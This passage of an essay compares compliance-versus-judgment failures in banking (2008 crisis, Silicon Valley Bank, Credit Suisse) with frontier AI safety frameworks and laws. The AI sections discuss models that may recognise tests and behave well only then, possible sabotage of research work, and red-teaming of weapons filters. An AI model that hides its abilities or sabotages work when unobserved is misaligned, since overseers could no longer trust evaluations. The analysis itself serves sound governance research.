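The comparison also has serious limits. The supervisors already knew which firms had lost money when they judged the firms' practices, and so did the managers they interviewed. Managers at a firm that had avoided losses would naturally describe their discussions as searching, even if the firm had just been lucky. The Senior Supervisors Group warned that it had covered only eleven firms and had finished its analysis before the turmoil was over. The report came out on 6 March 2008, and Bear Stearns collapsed later that month.

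The Senior Supervisors Group, whose members included Canada and Japan, returned to the subject in *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009). This time it also discussed how far firms thought they complied with supervisors' recommendations. In 2007 a firm that used several risk measures had probably chosen to, which revealed something about its managers. Once supervisors recommend the practice, a firm may adopt it just so it can report doing so.

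### What evidence of displacement would look like

A weak risk function and one displaced by a rule or an approval can look the same in a comparison of banks, because in both cases nobody examines the mortgages and the bank loses money. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to see what questions people asked before and after the rule or approval seemed to settle the matter.

Suppose a supervisor approves one bank's mortgage model in June 2007 and does not review a similar bank's until June 2008. If approval replaces a bank's own judgment, the first bank's risk committee should spend less time on mortgages from July 2007, or drop its harsher stress tests, while the second bank's committee carries on as before. If both banks' risk functions were weak, neither committee would have questioned mortgages much beforehand, and the approval would change nothing.

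Approval also lowers the bank's capital requirement, so the first bank might knowingly take more risk because doing so required less capital. A researcher could partly address this problem by looking at a risk that the approval did not cover, such as funding. A lower capital requirement for mortgages gives a committee no reason to stop asking how the bank would fund itself in a bad month. If those questions also stopped after the approval, misplaced reassurance would be a more likely explanation. Such a study would need the minutes of risk committees, which banks rarely publish.

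One of Ellul and Yerramilli's side results roughly fits what displacement predicts. Banks with more tier 1 capital relative to their assets had weaker risk functions, and this held when the study compared the same bank in different years. Directors who felt well capitalised may have seen less need for a powerful risk officer. But a bank with little capital has good reason to watch its risks more closely than a bank with plenty, so the pattern could arise without displacement. The study also measured capital against total assets, not the risk-weighted assets used in the main Basel requirement.

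Another way to test for displacement is to look at banks after rules are relaxed. In 2018 Congress relaxed several requirements for large American banks. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022), in *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, followed 91 bank holding companies from 2015 to early 2020 and found that the banks that benefited became riskier and more profitable and spent less on compliance. If compliance work had mainly kept skilled people from examining risks, one might have expected these banks to become safer. But the law also allowed them to do things that the old rules had prevented, and the added risk could have outweighed any improvement in judgment.

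## Whether reform ended the pattern: bank failures and supervision since 2009

Regulators in many countries had spent almost a decade adding requirements for banks by the time Congress relaxed those for large American banks in 2018. Basel III required more common equity than the earlier accords and introduced international minimum standards for leverage and liquidity. If meeting rules displaces judgment about risk, bankers should have judged risk worse under the new rules than they did in 2006.

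Counting bank failures can't show whether reform ended the pattern. A bank with three times as much capital can survive a mistake that would have ruined it in 2008, so fewer banks might fail even if their boards paid less attention to risk. Individual failures are more useful, because the reviews that follow sometimes reveal what bankers and supervisors stopped asking once a bank had met a requirement. Two large banks collapsed in March 2023: Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California, and Credit Suisse, which UBS took over in a rescue.

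### Reforms meant to restore judgment

The leverage ratio had predicted failures among the largest banks better than the risk-weighted ratio. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported on HBOS in April 2013. Its final report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), published that June, called the leverage ratio "the single most important tool" for making banks safer.

Supervisors also began to run their own stress tests. They choose a scenario, such as a deep recession with a fall in house prices, and estimate how much capital each bank would have left afterwards. The bank has to supply the figures even if its directors think the scenario implausible, so they cannot dismiss it the way Northern Rock's directors could dismiss the possibility that funding markets would close. However, a bank that passes can still conclude that it is safe against events the supervisor did not include.

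The commission wanted British regulators to use much more of their own judgment in place of "mechanical data collection and box ticking". It proposed that senior regulatory staff take personal responsibility for getting the information they needed to assess a bank's risks. It also wanted the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit to have direct access to the board, and some bonuses to be deferred for up to ten years.

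Its best-known proposal was to assign each key responsibility in a bank to a named senior banker, who would keep it even after delegating the work. If the regulator successfully acted against the bank, that person would have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the failing. Reckless conduct could lead to prison. The UK Government's *Government response to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* accepted the criminal offence and promised a new regime for bank staff. A later chair of the Treasury Committee said Parliament had enacted the senior managers regime.

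An executive named as responsible for a department has a strong reason to find out what it is doing. The commission thought senior bankers had previously had the opposite incentive. It wrote that they knew they would not be punished for what they could not see and "promptly donned the ...". But a named executive also needs records in case he has to prove that he took reasonable steps. He may question the mortgage desk because he is worried about it or because he wants his questions in the minutes, so Power's argument about defensive paperwork applies to him too.

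### The commission's criticism of the three lines model

Many banks had adopted the three lines model with regulators' encouragement, but the commission concluded that the model "appears to have promoted a wholly misplaced sense of security". In much of the system, it wrote, "processes were followed, but judgement was absent". Responsibilities had become blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge the people making loans and trades.

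The commission came even closer to describing the substitution when it criticised regulators. It said they had been complicit in letting banks outsource responsibility to them, by accepting "narrow conformity to rules as evidence of prudent conduct". Neither Turner nor Walker had made the charge so directly.

The commission's clearest example, though, concerns harm to customers rather than insolvency. Banks mis-sold huge amounts of payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover a borrower's repayments. Senior executives kept to their own interpretation of the detailed selling rules and neglected the broader duty to treat customers fairly. For years they ignored warnings from consumer groups and regulators, and they used legal challenges to delay action. Since they were fighting the regulator in court, they were not relying on its approval for reassurance. They seem to have used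 the rules as a defence, which is closer to box-ticking.

The commission's remark about blindfolds also conflicts with its remark about misplaced security, because an executive who avoids finding out about a risk may already suspect it exists, which someone with a false sense of security does not. Both kinds of executive probably existed, but the commission did not estimate how common either was.

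Banks kept using the model. Ten years later a review for the industry, FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), listed difficulties the model had contributed to, including siloed knowledge, disputed accountabilities, excessive duplication and doubts about expertise. It included a register of risks and possible remedies for firms to consider, and stated that this was not a set of standards.

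### Silicon Valley Bank's reassuring capital ratio

SVB took deposits from technology start-ups and their investors, and its assets grew from $71bn in 2019 to over $211bn in 2021. It put much of the money into long-term mortgage securities issued by the US government or its agencies, so defaults by the mortgage borrowers were unlikely to cost SVB anything. But when interest rates rise, old securities that pay low rates lose value, because investors can buy new ones that pay more.

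The Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, published a review of the failure in April 2023. One chapter, *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, compares SVB with other large American banks at the end of 2022, excluding the very largest.

| End of 2022 | SVB | Other large banks |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity as a share of risk-weighted assets | 12% | 10% |
| Securities as a share of total assets | 55% | 25% |
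| Uninsured deposits as a share of all deposits | 94% | 41% |

SVB looked safer than its peers on its capital ratio alone, but the ratio reflected little of its interest-rate risk, partly because of an accounting rule. A bank that intends to keep a security until it matures can record it at cost, even if its market price has fallen. SVB held about $91bn of securities this way, with an average duration of 6.2 years. Duration is roughly the percentage that a security's price falls when interest rates rise by one percentage point, so each further one-point rise would have reduced the securities' market value by about $5.6bn without changing their recorded value.

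Customers with uninsured deposits had good reason to leave if they doubted the bank. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21bn of other securities at a loss of $1.8bn and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew over $40bn the next day, and SVB expected them to withdraw more than $100bn the day after. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

Weaker rules explain some of this. After the 2018 law, the Federal Reserve reduced and delayed several requirements for banks of SVB's size. Under the previous rules, SVB would have had to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover a month of heavy withdrawals. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* estimates that SVB would have been about 9% short of that requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. SVB would also have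 had to count losses on securities classed as available for sale, which would have lowered its reported capital by $1.9bn. It might then have acted sooner, but the Federal Reserve accepted that stricter requirements might not have saved it.

### A limit met by changing an assumption

Silicon Valley Bank had intermittently breached its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with a breach by changing its model's assumption about how long depositors would stay.

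Suppose a bank has $100bn of assets with a duration of four years, $90bn of deposits and $10bn of equity. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, the assets lose $4bn in value. Low-interest deposits partly offset this loss because they are worth more to the bank when rates are high. The longer the bank expects those deposits to stay, the larger the offset.

| Effect of a one-point rise in rates | Deposits last 2 years | Deposits last 3 years |
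|---|---|---|
| Loss on assets | $4.0bn | $4.0bn |
| Offset from deposits | $1.8bn | $2.7bn |
| Net loss | $2.2bn | $1.3bn |
| Net loss as a share of equity | 22% | 13% |

If the bank's limit is 15% of equity, assuming that depositors stay an extra year turns a breach into compliance, even though the bank's securities and customers haven't changed. Rising rates give customers a reason to move their money sooner, so the new assumption would probably be less accurate than the old one. The Federal Reserve called SVB's change "counterintuitive".

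SVB treated liquidity in a similar way. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests. It switched to less conservative assumptions in the tests, and by March 2023 it had not finished arranging the extra funding it had planned. According to Bloomberg Tax's *SVB’s 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade*, the bank also dropped a measure of long-term interest-rate risk from its annual report. It could remove this warning and still comply because no rule required it to publish the figure.

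The managers who changed the deposit assumption knew about the breach, so the limit had not reassured them. They were gaming a rule, this time one the bank had set itself. Their pay gave them a motive, since it depended on short-term earnings and share returns, regardless of risk. SVB also removed hedges against rising rates while rates were rising. But a director who saw only that the bank was back within its limit would have had much the same problem as a director reading a capital ratio that conduits had improved. The Federal Reserve found that managers did not give the board adequate information about risk.

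### A compliance exercise

The Federal Reserve wrote that SVB's board often treated supervisors' concerns as "a compliance exercise rather than a critical risk-management issue". In 2009, Walker had suspected bank boards of something similar.

One episode at SVB supports the charge. In 2020 the bank hired consultants to compare its risk management with the stricter standards it would face once its assets passed $100bn, and they helped carry out a programme to close the gaps. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the board, the managers and the chief risk officer did not recognise that the programme was ineffective until supervisors began finding problems in late 2021. In August 2022, two years after the work began, papers for the board still listed gaps. The papers "seemed focused on compliance" with the standards and on answering supervisors, rather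 than on managing SVB's actual risks.

This is better evidence of compliance replacing risk judgment than most of what survives from 2008. SVB's leaders had a programme for meeting a standard and apparently took its progress as a sign that their risk management was sound. The programme could also have made the danger in the deposits harder to see, since SVB and its supervisors both spent considerable effort working out which rules applied and when.

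But the Federal Reserve had reason to present SVB's board in a bad light, because the board's failings made the Fed's own look less important. The word "seemed" also matters, because the reviewers were inferring an attitude from slides and memos. Directors may have understood the interest-rate risk and discussed it elsewhere, although the rest of the record makes this doubtful.

### How a good rating reduced scrutiny

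American examiners rate each bank on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, a system known as CAMELS. SVB's supervisors rated its liquidity "Strong", the top rating, until August 2022.

Guidelines for smaller banks told examiners to do lighter reviews where risk seemed low or a bank's practices were satisfactory. Partly because of the "Strong" rating, they did not examine SVB's liquidity management in depth. One examiner typically covered liquidity, interest-rate risk and the investment portfolio together. One of their standard measures, the ratio of core deposits to total assets, made SVB's funding look stable because it did not distinguish small insured accounts from very large uninsured ones.

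A larger and more specialised team took over in 2021 and began a full liquidity examination that August. The team found basic weaknesses in every area it reviewed. Many were failures to meet guidance that applied to banks of all sizes, so they would have been weaknesses even without the new standards for large banks. Earlier examiners would probably have found some of the same problems if they had looked properly.

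SVB's supervision partly shows how an approval affects later scrutiny. A favourable rating led to lighter examinations, which were less likely to find a reason to change it. The Federal Reserve found that the old rating had also set the new team's "default view" of SVB as a solid firm. Staff wondered whether they could reasonably issue a different rating so soon.

Some of this may have been triage rather than misplaced belief. About eight people supervised SVB before the new team of 20 arrived, and scheduled hours of supervision had fallen by over 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. With so few people, supervisors had to put some subjects last, and it made sense to choose those with good ratings. They also treated SVB's strong financial results as offsetting their concerns about its risk management. This was much the same defence that Mervyn King had imagined bankers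 making before 2007, when they would have pointed to their profits.

### Warnings that did not lead to action

By 2022 the Federal Reserve was clearly dissatisfied with SVB. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. But the ratings supervisors gave it in August 2022 were milder than the criticism in their letters.

| Subject | Rating in August 2022 | What supervisors told SVB |
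|---|---|---|
| Governance and controls | Less than satisfactory | Its risk-management programme "is not effective" (May 2022) |
| Liquidity | Satisfactory | Its practices "are below supervisory expectations" (November 2021) |
| Capital | Satisfactory, the highest grade | Its interest-rate simulations "are not reliable" (November 2022) |

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco sent SVB's chief executive the last warning, its *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022), less than four months before the run. In 2020 and 2021, supervisors had also noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk, but had mentioned them only as advice. They then spent over seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and SVB failed before they delivered it.

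Other Federal Reserve staff had seen the danger. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes an internal report from late 2021 that recorded SVB's breach of its interest-rate limits. In February 2023, a presentation to the Board in Washington named SVB as an example of a large firm with significant risks to its safety. The Board's staff and the San Francisco supervisors usually sought consensus before changing a rating, which slowed them down. Kaplan and Mikes had noticed the same difficulty in other disasters.

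When SVB failed its own liquidity stress tests, both the bank and its supervisors described the shortfall as "operational". The Federal Reserve later concluded that the shortfall had breached the liquidity regulation and that supervisors should have demanded immediate action. Stricter enforcement of an existing rule might therefore have helped, which counts against the view that attention to rules was the whole problem.

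### Credit Suisse met its requirements

Credit Suisse met all its regulatory capital and liquidity requirements days before its rescue, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn Swiss watchdog says* (2023). It is a clearer example than SVB of a bank that collapsed despite complying with the main ratios.

The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, published its account that December. FINMA (2023) wrote that Credit Suisse had carried out its strategy badly and suffered repeated scandals and management errors, until clients, investors and markets lost confidence in it. Clients withdrew so much money that by mid-March the bank was at risk of immediate insolvency. *Credit Suisse crisis FINMA report on lessons learned*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, reports FINMA's conclusion that neither the capital nor the liquidity buffer could contain the loss of confidence.

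FINMA had not taken the ratios as proof that the bank was sound. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews of Credit Suisse and recorded 382 points requiring action, according to Global Relay's *Swiss regulator calls for more powers after Credit Suisse collapse*. From 2012 until the rescue it also conducted 43 preliminary investigations and brought 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank. The Swiss government concluded that the bank's problems had continued for years despite closer supervision.

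Credit Suisse is therefore poor evidence that compliance stopped supervisors from looking for problems. They looked often and found many, but could not get the bank to change enough. FINMA said it had gone to the limits of its legal powers, as Swissinfo reported, and asked for the power to impose fines and for a senior managers regime. A supervisor explaining a failure has an interest in saying that it needed stronger powers, but the number of interventions makes the claim plausible. FINMA's counts do not show what Credit Suisse's own directors concluded from their ratios.

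The stress tests had a different weakness. The Swiss National Bank's scenarios assumed that a crisis would begin with an economic shock, but The Swiss Times' *SNB* (2023) quotes the central bank's conclusion that Credit Suisse's crisis came from repeated incidents inside the bank. A bank might survive every recession in a supervisor's scenarios and still lose its clients after a series of scandals, so a pass was not evidence of general safety, even if the test estimated loan losses perfectly.

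### The American turn away from process

Jeremy Newell, a bank regulatory lawyer, drew a different lesson from SVB's failure than the Federal Reserve did. In *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell* (2023), given to a House of Representatives subcommittee that May, he argued that examiners had been assertive enough but had concentrated on governance, compliance and paperwork and neglected the risks that could destroy the bank. He spoke for himself, though he was also a senior fellow at the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks.

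The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had made a similar complaint in 2009, when it recommended that supervisors put more emphasis on finding banks' actual risks and less on reviewing their controls. Newell thought supervisors had since done the opposite. He quoted new text in an examination manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, that described assessing a bank's risk function and internal audit as "an equal, if not more important goal" than assessing the risks in its business lines. Ten years earlier, the British commission had warned that regulators encouraged banks to rely too much on those functions.

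SVB's record partly supports Newell. The six liquidity findings that supervisors issued in November 2021 concerned the risk that later destroyed the bank. But in the leading one, they told SVB to produce a plan for improving how it managed liquidity, including its stress tests and contingency funding. SVB could make progress on such a plan while almost all its deposits remained uninsured and depositors could still withdraw them. Requiring SVB to hold more cash would have reduced the risk directly.

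In 2025 and 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, moved closer to Newell's position. They told examiners to focus on material financial risks and spend less effort on process and documentation.

SVB's failure is also a strong argument against this change. Examiners can concentrate on a material risk only after they have recognised it. The Federal Reserve's supervisors had not examined SVB's interest-rate risk thoroughly because they did not regard it as material until late 2022. An instruction to concentrate on material risks would have given them another reason not to examine it. Weak processes were among the earliest signs of trouble, and supervisors had noted failings in SVB's risk management since 2018, when the bank was still making good profits.

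The new instructions could also make examiners more hesitant. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that from about 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising one. In 2021 they dropped a planned enforcement agreement with SVB over its technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. According to a chapter title in *SVB and Beyond*, by Acharya, Cecchetti and colleagues, failures to detect and punish problems mattered far more than the 2019 rule changes. If so, examiners needed to act more readily on whatever kind of problem they found.

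Newell could reply that SVB's dangers could have been found quickly. Banks have to disclose unrealised losses in their accounts, and SVB reported its uninsured deposits in its regulatory returns. An examiner who had spent less time on committee structures could have put the two figures together. But the examiners who had looked at SVB least closely were already working under guidelines to focus on where the risk seemed greatest, and this had led them away from its liquidity.

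## The argument that frontier AI developers face the same mechanisms

Silicon Valley Bank got back within its own limit on interest-rate risk by changing an assumption in its model. Frontier AI developers also set many of their own limits and do much of the testing themselves. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have turned parts of the developers' voluntary policies into legal duties. A developer can now comply or fail to comply much as a bank can, so the mechanisms that critics blamed in banking could recur at AI developers.

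### How a safety framework works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve developers had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI testing organisation METR. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards.

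Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons of this kind that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic first develops a threat model, which describes who might do this and where they would need help. It then tests whether the AI model provides that help.

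Suppose testers give 60 science graduates a set of laboratory planning problems, letting half use the model and half use only a search engine. With the model, 15 of 30 succeed, compared with 6 of 30 without it. Staff then have to decide whether this is significant help, because the threshold doesn't include a number. They also have to consider whether the test showed the model's full ability, since bad prompting can make a model fail.

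Once a model has crossed this threshold, Anthropic runs filters that block dangerous requests, pays outsiders to look for ways around them, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Its other thresholds cover help with novel weapons, AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and AI that automates research.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each danger. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them with no human involved (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) names the company's Astra model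 as the first to reach that level.

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or release a model without adequate safeguards. It rewrote that policy in February 2026 and now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that sets out its evidence and explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

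### What the law now requires

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the rules repeatedly require developers to adopt a safety framework, publish it, and assess and reduce the risks of their models. The rules differ most on whether anyone outside the company has to check that it meets these duties.

| Rules | What developers must do | Outside audit |
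|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Write, publish and comply with a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk | Optional, but they must disclose whether they used one |
| New York, RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | Publish a safety protocol and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Optional, with the same disclosure |
| Illinois, SB 315 (approved by June 2026) | Similar duties | Compulsory, every year from 2028 |
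| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Under the code, set measurable tiers for each major risk, including at least one the model has not reached | The Act does not require it |

The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluation but removed the requirement before the final text.

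SB 53 obliges a developer to comply with its own framework but lets the developer define the thresholds in it. A company that set them too high could still comply fully, so compliance would show very little about whether the framework was adequate. Haldane and Madouros made a similar objection to letting banks use their own models.

This is partly because of how the laws came about. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. CSIS found that the strictest American proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed.

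### Two criticisms of the frameworks

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* examines five frameworks, the newest from March 2025. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it in their own names for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They think building superintelligence at the present level of understanding would most likely cause a disaster, but their criticism of the frameworks doesn't depend on that view.

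Collman and colleagues argued that developers list the dangers they can think of and guard against those, but do not estimate the chance that they have overlooked a danger, that a test has missed an ability, or that a safeguard will fail. Their clearest example is Anthropic's treatment of persuasion. Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments, but in the same policy it promised a compelling case that the threats it had not examined posed no substantial risk. Collman and colleagues thought that poor understanding of a danger was no reason to leave it out of the total risk.

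Suppose a developer examines four dangers and correctly puts the chance of a catastrophe from each at 0.1%, or about 0.4% together. If the dangers it has not examined add another 2%, the total is about 2.4%. Every figure in the developer's report is correct, but the report omits more than four-fifths of the risk. UBS had much the same problem when its internal reports stopped including super senior securities.

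Collman and colleagues, however, charge developers both with overconfidence and with avoiding honest estimates because these would alarm investors and politicians. A company that hides its doubts has not mistaken compliance for safety, so the second charge is closer to the account in which bankers knew what they were doing. Readers can't tell from the wording of a public policy which charge is right.

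Anthropic has also changed its practice since then, and now describes its Risk Reports as quantifying risk across its deployed models. The contents list of its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on limitations, one of which is that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Many of the headings give conclusions in words such as "very unlikely" rather than the probabilities Collman and colleagues had asked for.

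*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study, compared five AI developers' safety frameworks with international risk-management standards. In those standards, risk depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Aviation regulators, for example, accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI developers' thresholds instead describe what a model can do, and the study found that they connect to risk only implicitly.

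In the test with 60 graduates, the model raised the success rate from 20% to 50%. To estimate risk from that result, someone also has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many would get past the safeguards, and how many could do the laboratory work as well as plan it. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers relied heavily on model tests and did not make clear how they arrived at these further estimates. They also noted several times that the companies might have this reasoning internally.

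The proposed remedy is to bring the frameworks closer to the international standards, with explicit definitions, justified thresholds and documented decisions. This could help, because justifying a threshold requires judgment. But Power would probably have worried that the documentation would end up serving auditors.

Both papers show gaps in what developers have published, but neither shows that staff at a developer stopped looking for dangers because they had met a requirement. Evidence of that has to come from how each of the five banking mechanisms appears in practice. A parallel counts as observed if a developer or reviewer has recorded it, as plausible if the conditions for it exist but no one has recorded the effect, and as speculative if it depends on motives or beliefs that the evidence doesn't show.

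### Attention diverted to the test schedule

Turner thought that work on Basel II had taken skilled people away from liquidity. Anthropic has reported a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its first policy required it to test its models comprehensively every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, because the schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) added that it had completed one round three days late and that the delay had improved the tests.

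At least one developer, Anthropic, has therefore observed diversion in its own work. The evidence is better than Turner's in one respect, because the company that did the work identified the problem and changed the rule. But Anthropic was also explaining why it had missed its own deadline, and a longer interval gives a dangerous ability more time to go unnoticed. The effort also moved from one kind of safety test to another, and nobody at Anthropic reported neglecting a whole category of risk, the way supervisors had neglected liquidity.

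Developers now have more risk documents to write. Besides its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes system cards, which describe the tests and safeguards for a new model. If it decides that an unreleased model in internal use poses significantly more risk than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. In the August Risk Report, the part on misaligned AI alone is more than 60 pages long. Developers also publish documents to address specific regulatory obligations, as OpenAI did with its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

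This work plausibly takes time from the few people who understand the models best, but a page count can't establish that, because it doesn't show how many hours they spend on reports or what they would otherwise have investigated. Writing a report can also lead staff to investigate something they would have skipped. Anthropic says it puts legal requirements in separate documents so that its main policy can concentrate on the most serious risks, which might limit the time diverted.

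### A score in place of the risk

Bank directors took comfort from value at risk while their banks' total assets grew. A measure called perplexity could mislead people in a similar way. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have suggested using perplexity, together with other tests, to set common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities.

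Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers look at the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, take the geometric mean of those probabilities, and divide 1 by it:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that gave 50% has a perplexity of 2.

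OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. So a developer could make a model much better at breaking into computers by teaching it to reason for longer, without changing its perplexity. The published figures also come from OpenAI's internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

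This parallel is plausible but has not been observed. OpenAI has only proposed the measure, wants other tests as well, and would make passing the first limit depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. Its chief scientist explained the measure's weaknesses before anyone had adopted it. In most current frameworks, the threshold is a description, and a test score is only evidence of whether a model has reached it. METR's survey named xAI and Magic as the two developers that relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

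Test scores can still become uninformative as models improve. Suppose a developer uses 50 research tasks to check whether a model could replace its researchers, and rules this out if the model completes fewer than 25. Once new models complete 48, the developer can no longer rule it out on the basis of the test. But the score doesn't establish that the models could replace researchers either, because a researcher's job includes a lot that no list of tasks covers.

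Anthropic ran into a similar difficulty in February 2026. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore wrote a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, although the policy required one only above the threshold. This is roughly the opposite of the substitution, because the company examined the risk more closely when its test became less useful.

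Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. A model might sabotage 2% of tasks in ordinary use, but recognise 90% of tests and behave well in those. In 1,000 test tasks, staff would then see about 2 cases of sabotage on average instead of 20, and this underestimate would grow as the model became better at spotting tests. Value at risk had a similar flaw, since it was lowest when banks were taking on the most risk.

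Anthropic also acknowledges this in its August Risk Report, which lists among its limitations that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. Collman and colleagues make the more general point that a test shows the least a model can do, not the most. The loss of reliability has therefore been observed in at least one important area, while people's continued reliance on the tests is only plausible. The specialists who write the reports clearly know about the problem, but a director or official who reads only the conclusion may not.

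### Records an auditor can check

Anthropic's policy contains an unusually clear example of the kind of check that worried Power. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments. It specifies that the review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

A reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time, that the chief executive approved it, and that at least 200 employees received an unredacted copy, all without judging whether the model is dangerous.

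In a separate review, outside experts assess whether Anthropic's reasoning is sound and say where they disagree. The procedural check happens every year, but the policy requires this review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. In other cases, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees it alongside the board, can ask for a review. Anthropic says it wants outside review to become normal practice, and that no established organisations or procedures for it exist yet.

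A list that Anthropic published in 2024 shows how little a count of breaches can reveal. After a year under its first policy, it reported four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some of the specified tasks with ones it thought better, without first updating the policy.
- It left some basic techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason step by step.
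- It did not design the tests in one area to establish the safety margin the policy called for.

An auditor of procedures would record four breaches. If Anthropic's account is right, the late tests and the replaced tasks probably improved its understanding. Leaving out the techniques could have made a model look less capable than it was, which is the error the tests are meant to prevent. Anthropic judged that all four breaches posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance.

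The company also sets itself public goals and grades its own progress, and it can meet some of these goals without changing its safeguards. By April 2026, for example, it had completed one that called for an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve them. Another goal required an automated method of finding ways around its weapons filters that matched or beat everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to do the same. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met that goal in October, almost three months early. To do so, it had to find actual weaknesses, although it still judged the result itself.

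Laws that bind developers to their own frameworks might make them write more vaguely, since precise promises are easier to break. This would fit Power's argument about defensive language, though it remains speculative. Anthropic has replaced lists of required controls with a general demand for strong arguments, but it began loosening its requirements in October 2024, almost a year before California's governor signed SB 53. It said fixed lists were too rigid.

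The audit trail itself is observed. Whether it reassures anyone who would otherwise have kept asking questions is speculative.

### Outside review read as endorsement

RBS told investors that the FSA had "endorsed" its Basel II programme, when the FSA had agreed only to a method of calculating capital. AI developers increasingly have outside reviews that they could overstate in the same way.

In November 2026 METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An announcement that METR agreed the risk was low would be accurate, but it would omit the finding about the threshold, which mattered more for what came next.

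A reader would also find it hard to check METR's conclusions. METR had extensive confidential access, and in return Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had removed the analysis of what might slow further acceleration, which is one of the things an outsider would most want to know.

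But the review is also evidence against the parallel, because it is harder for a company to exaggerate a reviewer's endorsement when the reviewer is free to contradict the company. METR published its disagreement, whereas the FSA had kept its capital guidance to banks confidential. Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's staff, went further and said that, from her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

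Government testing could be easier to misread as proof of safety. By June 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements to test models from five developers before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, discussed an order the White House was then considering, in remarks quoted by CSIS. He wanted future models to go through a process so that they would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe".

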